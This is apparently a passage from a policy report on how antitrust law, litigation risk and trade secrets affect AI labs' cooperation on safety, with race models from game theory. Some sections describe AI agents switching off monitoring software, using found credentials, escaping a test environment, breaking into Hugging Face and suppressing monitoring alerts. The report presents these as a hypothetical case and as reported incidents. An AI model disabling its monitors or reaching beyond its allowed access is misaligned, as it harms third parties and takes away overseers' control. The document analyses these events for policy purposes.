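Labs would want to argue that a pause protects the public. The main obstacle to this argument is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition is good for the public, so courts could not accept the argument that competition is too dangerous in a particular industry.

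Under the rule of reason, therefore, a benefit counts only if it is a benefit to competition. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. The scale of the danger does set AI apart, but the harm to outsiders does not. A collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Supreme Court still rejected the society's rule.

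*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) is somewhat more helpful to the labs. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs US college sports, had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The U.S. Supreme Court said it would ordinarily condemn such limits per se, but it applied the rule of reason because college sport cannot exist unless the teams agree on some restrictions, such as the rules of the game. The limits still failed that test. Labs would struggle to use the same argument, since they already sell AI models without agreeing on when to release them.

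Felstead also cites this decision for the idea that courts may avoid the per se rule when an arrangement is new to them, but the Court said its ruling did not rest on that ground. Other decisions do support the idea, including *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), which concerned joint licensing of music. Labs could fairly say that no judge has experience with a pause in AI development.

Later case law has not made it easier to defend an agreement by its social value. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order barring the NCAA from limiting education-related benefits for college athletes. The Court said it had regularly refused to give special treatment to restraints on competition that had important social aims.

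A possible way around this is to present safety rules as a remedy for a market failure. Customers cannot easily tell how safe a model is, so unsafe products may drive out safer ones. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* argues that a professional body for AI engineers could forbid its members to build unsafe AI, much as medical and bar associations set ethical rules. According to the paper, such a rule might qualify for the rule of reason if it corrected a market failure and did not directly affect prices or output, but the paper does not predict that the rule would survive in court. The output condition is hard to meet because a ban on building some models would lead labs to make fewer of them. AI engineers also have no professional body with the authority of a bar association.

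### The research-venture statute

The U.S. Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk for some joint research. The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, which extended a 1984 law, requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Its definition of a joint venture includes experiments, tests of models and prototypes, and the exchange of research information, so shared safety tests and work on common evaluation methods would probably qualify.

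Partners can get further protection by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. Plaintiffs can then recover only their actual loss instead of three times as much. In the earlier example, with the rule of reason and a 10 percent chance of losing, this would reduce *L* from 50 to 30. The partners can also recover their legal fees if a suit was frivolous. In return, they let the government publish their names and a general description of the project.

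The Act does not protect a pause. It excludes agreements that restrict what a partner provides to customers or produces outside the venture. It also excludes limits on a partner's other research unless they are needed to protect confidential information. An agreement to stop training and releasing models could fall under all three exclusions. That would not make the pause illegal, but the labs would not have the Act's protection. Felstead proposes an amendment to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

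The statute also suits planned projects better than urgent ones. Its rule-of-reason protection covers people "making or performing a contract", and the notification period starts with a written agreement. Just Security argues that formal contracts are often impractical for fast-moving security research. A researcher who finds a weakness and wants to warn a rival the same afternoon will not have a contract in place.

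The Act has separate terms for standards bodies. They protect the organisation that writes a standard but expressly exclude the companies that take part. The organisation must be open and balanced, decide by consensus and allow appeals. The terms also exclude price setting and market division but do not mention output, so they might cover an organisation whose safety standard kept some models off the market. Felstead asks whether a shared auditor could act as a standards body. Even if it could, the labs that followed its instructions might still be liable.

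Another statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, lets companies share information about cyber threats. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it already covers relevant AI research, but Just Security considers current AI risks outside its scope. The exemption bill of July 2026 would remove that doubt by creating a defence for good-faith work on listed AI risks (Senator Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026).

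### Advice from the antitrust agencies

Labs can ask the Justice Department about a project before they start. The Department resumed its business review letters on 8 July 2026 after a gap of about five years, according to *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. It issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, usually within three to six months. From 2009 to 2019 it received fewer than five requests a year, but in 2020 it issued nine letters as companies sought clarity during the pandemic.

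To get a letter, a company must hand over all relevant data, and the Department may still decline to give an opinion. Morrison Foerster warns that staff shortages could slow replies. Labs could tolerate a six-month wait for a reply about a permanent incident-sharing programme, but a reply about a newly discovered weakness would come too late to be useful. They could partly solve this by asking in advance about a standing procedure for emergencies.

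The Justice Department and the FTC also used to offer general guidance. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors included "safety zones" for projects they would presume lawful. One zone covered partners with a combined market share of up to 20 percent. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Frontier labs would have had difficulty meeting these conditions. If only the four biggest labs counted, a project between two of them would leave only two others, one fewer than the research zone required.

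Under the guidelines, the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a restriction outside the safety zones if it was reasonably necessary for a beneficial joint project, even if it belonged to a type that courts might otherwise condemn per se. The guidelines did not bind courts, but company lawyers could cite them.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. They said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now chairman of the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. When the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, Ferguson said the previous administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment".

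Comments on the inquiry were due by 24 April. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked specifically for guidance on AI safety and security in a submission dated May. RAND and several other research organisations made similar requests. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They had issued nothing on AI security by early August and do not appear to have published draft guidelines since.

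Officials have given mixed signals in the meantime. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the division was watching information-sharing among AI companies but was open to "creative solutions" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). Ferguson wants clearer rules for business in general but doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for exemptions. New guidelines may therefore help with joint testing without offering any reassurance about a pause.

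### European and British law

Labs that sell in Europe must also comply with EU and UK competition law, wherever they make their agreements. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and the UK's Competition Act 1998 has a very similar rule. Neither has a strict equivalent of the per se rule, because companies can defend any agreement by showing that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. An agreement to limit output would rarely meet all four conditions.

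EU rules automatically protect some joint research but, like the US statute, generally exclude agreements to limit output. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel emissions better than the law required. Unlike that agreement, which made products worse for the public, a safety pause would be meant to protect people, but it would also limit technical development.

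Private suits are less threatening in Europe because plaintiffs recover their actual loss, not three times as much, but fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The UK has gone further than the United States in counting benefits to people who do not buy the product. Under 2023 guidance from its competition authority, companies can count the benefits of a climate agreement to all UK consumers, but the guidance covers only environmental agreements and does not extend to AI.

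The EU also makes some coordination unnecessary, because its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. European officials do not seem eager to relax competition law further. The EU's antitrust chief argued in September 2026 that competition in AI reduces risk, Law360 reported.

### What antitrust experts recommended

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts whether existing law was adequate for agreements among AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, or whether such agreements needed an exemption or guidance. Most rejected an exemption and many favoured guidance, but their reasons differed.

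One expert thought the labs had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public, and preferred regulation in advance to any agreement among them. Another accepted that legal uncertainty might discourage useful cooperation but saw little reason to add many special exceptions to the law. This expert suggested a standards organisation might deal with safety under existing rules. A third supported an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, because the alternative was "a slippery slope".

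The most detailed objection came from an expert who disputed that existing law could weigh safety against lost competition. The expert thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably ruled this out and that antitrust agencies lacked the expertise to do it. The expert also thought that if agencies accepted safety as a reason for suppressing competition, companies would ask them to accept other social goals too. This expert wanted guidance instead of a statute, because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance when technology changes.

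Guidance from the antitrust agencies can clarify how they treat joint tests and information-sharing, but it cannot change what *Professional Engineers* allows a court to consider. Private plaintiffs could also still challenge a pause. To let labs agree on a binding pause, Congress would have to exempt the agreement or require the pause itself.

### From legal risk to company decisions

Antitrust risk varies greatly between projects. The strongest legal objections apply to pauses and binding release standards, while most tests and exchanges of safety information would probably survive a challenge. If labs responded only to this risk, they would cooperate freely on the legally safer projects and avoid the others.

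AI labs' lawyers may be wary of much more than the conduct that courts are likely to condemn. Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that antitrust concerns had made its members "take a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, according to Just Security. Such a discussion should carry far less legal risk than a joint pause in AI development. However, Meserole represents companies that would benefit from more legal protection.

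Court records cannot show how common this is. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, argues that legal uncertainty does harm mainly when it leads companies to narrow, delay or abandon projects. Those projects produce no judgments, but neither do projects that a lab abandons for commercial reasons, so a lack of cases is compatible with either legal uncertainty or commercial motives.

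AI labs continued to cooperate after the guidelines were withdrawn in December 2024. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models later that year. This is some evidence that cooperation did not depend on the guidelines. It is weak evidence about the effect of antitrust law as a whole, because the guidelines contained nothing specific to AI, both projects were low-risk, and concern about AI may have been growing at the same time.

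The legal risk of a pause is serious enough that a careful lawyer could advise against it even if every executive wanted one. Even with the lawyer's approval, the executives would not know whether their rivals would stop or whether stopping was worth the lost business.

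## Lawsuits, disclosure and trade secrets as legal barriers

Even with an antitrust exemption, a lab that told a rival about a failure would face legal risks. The message could help someone sue the sender, and it could weaken the recipient's position in court if the recipient did nothing. It might also reveal a trade secret, break a promise to a customer or contradict what the sender has told investors.

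### One incident, from first message to courtroom

Suppose in an internal test, Lab A's coding agent switches off the software that monitors it and logs in to an outside service with a password it found online. An engineer at Lab A suspects Lab B's agent would do the same and emails a counterpart there, attaching the logs and a guess at the cause.

A year later Lab A's agent does it again and damages another company's systems, and that company sues. In a US civil case each side can demand documents relevant to the dispute, a process called discovery. Marking the email confidential does not protect it from discovery, although a judge can keep it from the public. The plaintiff can also subpoena Lab B's copy. The email is not privileged, because it does not ask for legal advice. Even a privileged memo normally loses its protection once a company shows it to a rival. Courts make an exception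 for parties with a common legal interest, but in 2016 New York's highest court limited that exception to pending or reasonably anticipated litigation.

The email is evidence of what Lab A knew and when. To prove negligence, the plaintiff must show that the lab failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and the lab will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable if the email described the same failure a year earlier. If the lab knew and did nothing, a jury may add punitive damages. US courts generally stop plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof of negligence, but they do not reliably exclude the analysis behind the repair.

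State officials have already demanded that a lab keep records of this kind. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states told OpenAI to preserve everything about its internal reviews of the attack, any earlier unauthorised access by its models, and any concerns or recommendations about safeguards. The demand would cover an email to a rival about an earlier incident. The officials wrote that OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks" and warned that courts could punish it for failing to preserve the material.

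How much the email adds to Lab A's risk depends on what its internal records already show, because a plaintiff can demand those too. If *s* is the chance of a lawsuit, *D* is the plaintiff's loss, and the email raises the chance of losing from *q*₀ to *q*₁, the extra expected cost is

*s*(*q*₁ − *q*₀)*D*

In a hypothetical case, a lab has a 20 percent chance of being sued over a failure and would lose 100 units if the plaintiff won. If the lab's own reports already give the plaintiff a 60 percent chance of winning, and an email telling other labs about the failure raises that to 65 percent, the email adds 1 unit to the lab's expected loss. If the lab wrote little down and the email raises the plaintiff's chance from 30 to 65 percent, it adds 7 units. Labs that document their failures carefully therefore have less to lose by telling others about them.

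### What the receiving lab now knows

Lab B has no general duty to fix Lab A's product, but it must take reasonable care with its own, and it now knows of a specific danger. Plaintiffs already use ignored warnings as evidence. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings" about ChatGPT. A rival's email would be an external warning. According to PPC Land (2026), the suit was filed in June 2026 and includes claims of negligence and of strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness.

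The next example, with invented numbers, shows when Lab B would rather not hear. An incident would cause a loss of 100, and the victim would certainly sue.

| Lab B's position | Chance of an incident | Chance of losing the suit | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody warns it | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| It gets a warning and does nothing | 10% | 70% | 7 |
| It gets a warning and fixes the flaw | 2% | 30% | 0.6, plus the cost of the fix |

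If the fix costs less than 2.4, Lab B is glad to get the warning. If it costs between 2.4 and 6.4, Lab B will make the fix because ignoring the warning would be worse, but it would rather not have known. The warning makes the public safer in this range, but Lab B has a reason to discourage such emails. If the fix costs more than 6.4, Lab B ignores the warning and accepts the higher legal risk.

Fixing a flaw can put a lab behind its competitors. Changing a monitoring rule may take an afternoon, but retraining a model could delay its release by months. The legal risk of receiving a warning is therefore greatest where competitive pressure is also strong, and an interview with Lab B's managers might not reveal which of the two had deterred them.

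### Trade secrets, customers and investors

US law protects a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Sharing it with someone who has no duty of confidence ends the protection. A confidentiality agreement solves most of this problem for the lab that shares, say, the design of a monitoring system. But if the recipient later builds a similar system, it may have to show that it did so independently. Labs do sue each other over trade secrets. In 2025, Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining xAI's secrets by hiring its staff.

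Describing a failure usually gives away little, but the training method that fixes it may be valuable. Much of the harm from revealing such a method is commercial and would exist without trade-secret law, so trade secrecy supports the legal explanation less than it first appears to. In the rule for joining a project, this commercial harm is part of *c* if the rival uses the method with permission and part of *h* if the rival breaks its promise.

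Incident logs may also contain customers' prompts and personal data. EU privacy law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data, and contracts with business customers often restrict how a lab may use their data. Lab A could remove names and rewrite the prompts, but this takes time and may lose the detail Lab B needs to reproduce the failure.

Investors can also sue a publicly traded company for describing a problem as a mere possibility when it has already happened. In 2018 Google found that a software flaw had exposed data from its social network, Google+. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and the company kept quiet for months. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue claims over quarterly reports that had not mentioned the flaw, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, later settled for $350 million. If a publicly traded lab emailed a rival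 about a safety problem without telling its investors, the investors could likewise use the email as evidence that the lab knew.

US securities rules also limit when listed companies can privately give important information to investors who might trade on it. An engineer at a rival lab would not normally count as such an investor, but Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic. A confidentiality agreement would address this restriction too.

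### The 2026 actions against the labs

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

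OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state wants a court to order changes, take any profits from the alleged violations and impose a $2,500 penalty on each of the two defendants per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. It could instead count misleading statements or affected customers, which might produce a far larger sum, and an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company even more.

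The state also cites a report that OpenAI chose to publish, which disclosed that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. That argument could help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals, but it also suggests that the danger was well known.

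OpenAI's response to the state's subpoenas included redacted copies of a few dozen external communications describing security incidents, according to the California Attorney General. These may have gone to affected companies or officials rather than to rival labs. The case centers on the difference between what OpenAI knew and what it told the public, so a lab that was open with its rivals but silent in public would face the same accusation.

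The FTC's investigation is at an earlier stage. The agency is looking into possible violations of consumer protection law but has not accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking it. On 14 October it demanded documents from both companies. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarises an account from a person familiar with the matter. The agency also planned to send demands to other AI organisations. If these include outside evaluators or the Frontier Model Forum, the FTC could also obtain information that labs had shared with them. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

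Public Citizen and three other nonprofits went further on 12 November, asking a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups allege that the companies are breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by building systems they know they cannot control.

Their evidence of that knowledge includes the companies' own public statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes very badly. It also cites a securities filing, made only two days earlier, in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company preparing to sell shares has to describe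 such risks to investors, and plaintiffs can then quote those descriptions against it.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight states and five sets of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI in one week of October. None of these lawsuits is known to depend on information that one lab gave another, but they show how often a frank internal email might end up in court.

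### Reports that the law requires

Other laws require labs to disclose incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting.

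The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

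These reports are a poor substitute for warning a rival directly. They go to officials, and California exempts them from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that combines incidents and removes names, but it would reach Lab B too late and probably without the technical detail it needs. Many near misses also fall below the reporting threshold, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Lab A's first incident hurt nobody, so the lab might not have to report it.

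Mandatory reports could still make private sharing less risky. A lab that has already reported an incident to the state reveals less by telling a competitor about it, and can no longer hope to keep it entirely secret. Governments could also pass technical warnings to other labs without naming the source, but the three laws do not create a routine system for doing so.

### When liability favours cooperation

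Liability can also push labs towards sharing. In a negligence case, a plaintiff can use a company's departure from common industry practice as evidence against it, while following that practice gives the company a partial defence. If most labs adopted a safeguard after exchanging incident reports, a lab that ignored it would be easier to sue. Staying out of the exchange would offer little protection once the safeguard was widely known, because courts also consider what a careful company should have known.

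Common practice is not a complete defence, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, though carrying radios was not yet general custom. The judges reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. So an agreement among AI labs to share nothing and keep standards low would not reliably protect them from liability. A lab that learns of a cheap fix from a rival and installs it is less likely to have an accident or lose in court.

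The evidence from 2026 shows plaintiffs and officials using companies' candour against them, but the examples involve public statements and internal warnings. None shows a lab abandoning an exchange with a rival for fear of a lawsuit, so they do not establish that legal risk prevents cooperation. OpenAI also published damaging findings about its own agents. Telling a rival about a failure that is already public adds almost no legal risk, so liability cannot explain silence toward rivals about those incidents. It might explain silence about the more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had disclosed to California but not to the public, but a wish to avoid alarming customers would explain that equally well.

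The timing also suggests that these lawsuits explain little of the lack of cooperation. All the government actions described here date from 2026, and labs shared little before then. A general fear of litigation could have deterred labs earlier, but the new cases are evidence of that fear only if labs now cooperate less on incidents while continuing work that creates no record of them.

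## Game theory and laboratory experiments

Economists have modelled rivalry between firms that face no legal barriers and decide whether to race or hold back based only on profit and danger. Experimenters have paid people to play similar games. These studies identify conditions under which removing a legal barrier would make no difference, but they don't measure how much antitrust law deters real labs.

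### Early models of an AI race

The best-known early model comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and the team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

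Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0, a team is just as happy if a rival builds safe AI. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Suppose capability lies between 0 and μ, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning but makes a win worth less. With *n* teams, these effects balance at a safety level of

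μ / (*ne*)

or at full safety if the result is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

The result changes if every team knows every other team's capability. A leader that is Δ ahead of the second team cannot choose a safety level above Δ/*e*, because the second team would then do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. The table shows the average chance of disaster when μ = 1, assuming the leader chooses the highest safety level within this limit.

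| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Knowing how far along their rivals are makes this race more dangerous, because leads are often small. A close follower learns that it could take the lead by cutting safety slightly, so the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead.

Three years later, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield published five conditions for cooperation that partly match this model. Enmity increases what they call exposure, because it makes losing to a rival worse. However, the model has no counterpart to trust, because the teams choose only once and cannot react to each other. Knowing a rival's capabilities is also different from knowing what it will do.

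*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, keeps the single choice but varies the structure of the industry. In its model, splitting the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Real labs watch each other and can change course, and Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the total of its past development. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is between 0 and 1.

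A disaster cannot occur while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can occur at any time, at a yearly rate λ that may rise as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm crossed the threshold.

Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *A*′ earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A* − β*A*′)

Each firm's own progress raises its profit at the proportional rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. The firms care only about profits, and they discount future profits at a rate *r*. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

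The analysis centres on two strategies, racing and pacing. A firm that races always develops at full speed. Under pacing, tied firms race up to the safety threshold and then advance with it at speed *g*. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may slow down or pause to let it. A leader already far above the threshold keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of danger and lost growth. Pacing is therefore harder to start once capabilities are well ahead of safety.

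### When pacing pays more than racing

Suppose the firms are tied exactly at the threshold and the danger above it is constant. If they pace together, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without risk. For each unit of current profit, this is worth

1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)]

If they race together, their profits grow at the full rate α − β, but the chance of disaster acts like an extra discount rate. Racing is worth

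1 / [*r* − (α − β) + λ]

Pacing pays at least as much when its denominator is no larger than that of racing:

*r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* − (α − β) + λ

The discount rate cancels, leaving

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If α − β is 0.10 a year, pacing is worthwhile when the yearly danger is at least 5 percent for *g* = 0.5, or 2 percent for *g* = 0.8. If safety research is faster, the firms don't have to slow down as much, so they give up less profit growth.

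Two firms that cared only about profit would still prefer to race even if the annual risk of disaster were just below 5 percent, which adds up to a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years.

This condition compares what the firms earn if they both pace with what they earn if they both race. It does not establish that either outcome is stable, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing its behaviour alone. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for stability:

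- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent joint pacing is not. This cutoff is the same as the payoff condition, because a firm that races is sure to earn at least the joint racing payoff, whatever its rival does.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing is not. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Both strategies are stable at the cutoffs and between them. The upper cutoff contains α instead of α − β because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth and gets nothing in return. When both firms slow down, each also benefits from its rival's slower progress, so pacing becomes worthwhile at a lower level of danger.

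In the table, α − β is always 0.10, but the firms hurt each other more in the last two rows.

| α | β | *g* | Only racing is stable | Both are stable | Only pacing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 | below 5% | 5% to 7.5% | above 7.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.8 | below 2% | 2% to 3% | above 3% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.5 | below 5% | 5% to 15% | above 15% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.8 | below 2% | 2% to 6% | above 6% |

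If the danger grows with the gap, λ in these conditions becomes an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is with the growing danger.

In this model, firms can hold back without an agreement because each observes its rival's capability and responds to it, so antitrust law plays no part. When the danger is below the lower cutoff, neither an antitrust exemption nor better verification would produce pacing. The firms race because both earn more by racing, unlike the two labs under strong competitive pressure in the earlier payoff table, which would both have gained by holding back. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for crossing the safety threshold, would help.

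Threats do not change this. Two firms could tacitly agree to pace, and to race forever if either stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for any danger up to the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing only if the payoff from joint pacing is at least as high as that from joint racing.

Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that would race no matter what. Slowing down until the rival catches up would earn the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 from racing. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but it is enough to keep both firms racing, even though each would earn more if both paced.

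The model does not cover how firms would move from racing to pacing. If they had to discuss the move first, antitrust law could matter after all.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Labs use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals see a new capability only after a lag. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the capability produces neither profit nor danger until then. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag, which its rival cannot close even by racing.

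Between the cutoffs, pacing is therefore stable only if the lag is short enough. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to invented values: α = 0.30, β = 0.20, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.15.

| Yearly danger above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 8% | About 3 years |
| 10% | Nearly 6 years |
| 15% or more | Any lag |

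Secrecy does the most damage when pacing is only slightly more profitable than racing. It also matters more between close competitors. With weaker rivalry (α = 0.15 and β = 0.05) and a danger of 6 percent, pacing would survive a lag of almost five years instead of one year.

An outside evaluator who reported on unreleased models would shorten the lag. Firms that interact repeatedly can use such information to catch a cheater. In Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowing more about rivals increases the danger, because teams choose only once and can use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice.

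### When firms doubt that a rival would ever stop

The September model includes hidden progress but no doubt about a rival's character. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies that doubt. In this earlier model, from July, a firm that stops developing can never restart. The danger comes only from development, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

If two firms see each other's decisions immediately and know that both are rational, neither develops past the point where the danger outweighs the profit from going further. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

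Fudenberg and Koh then suppose a rival may be a type that never stops. A firm can stop first and hope its rival follows when the news arrives, or the two firms can stop on a date they both expect. In the paper's main case, stopping together requires less trust than stopping first.

They illustrate the model with α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and *r* = 0.1. If these are yearly rates and news that a rival has stopped takes two years to arrive on average, their formulas give these results:

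| Chance each firm gives that its rival is rational | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Racing forever and stopping together are both stable, but neither firm will stop first |
| Above 17% | Stopping together is stable, and the chance of two rational firms racing forever shrinks as trust grows |

Very little trust is enough here because the danger is extreme. A yearly rate of 1 means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year.

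A modest improvement in verification could undermine a joint pause that a large improvement would support. A firm that is supposed to stop on a certain date may be tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, and it loses less by waiting if that proof arrives sooner. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. Stopping together is stable if news that a rival has stopped takes three years on average to arrive, but not if it takes one year. If the news takes six months, firms can coordinate again, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon.

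The difference between stopping first and stopping together also matters under antitrust law. A firm can stop first without consulting anyone, but two firms would struggle to settle on a common date without discussing it, and a plaintiff would present that discussion as evidence of an agreement. At intermediate levels of trust, antitrust law could therefore obstruct a joint stop, the only kind both firms would accept.

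These results assume that the danger ends when development does. If the most advanced technology stays dangerous after the firms stop, a danger that is high but no longer growing does not restrain them. Raising the danger by a constant amount makes them race for longer, because they have less future profit to protect. In the September model, by contrast, a pause lets safety research catch up and remove the danger.

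### Cartels in the laboratory

Experiments on price-fixing show how people behave when they would gain by restraining themselves together but the law forbids it. A cartel has a very different purpose from a safety pause, but its members face a similar temptation to cheat.

In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) paired participants, who competed to sell similar products. Each round, both chose a price from 0 to 12. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points. If both charged 9, each earned 180, but if one charged 7 instead, that participant earned 296 and the other earned 20. After each round, the pair had an 85 percent chance of continuing.

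Before setting prices, the pair could spend 30 seconds agreeing on a price, which counted as forming an illegal cartel. A member could then report the cartel, either secretly before the other saw its price or openly afterwards. An imaginary competition authority might also detect the cartel by chance.

The experiment had eight versions, with different fines, chances of detection and rules on reporting. Two combinations had the same expected fine of 20 points a round: 1,000 points with a 2 percent chance of detection, and 200 points with a 10 percent chance. Another combined a fine of 1,000 points with no chance of detection. In some versions, a leniency policy spared a member from the fine if it alone reported the cartel, while in others a member that reported still paid.

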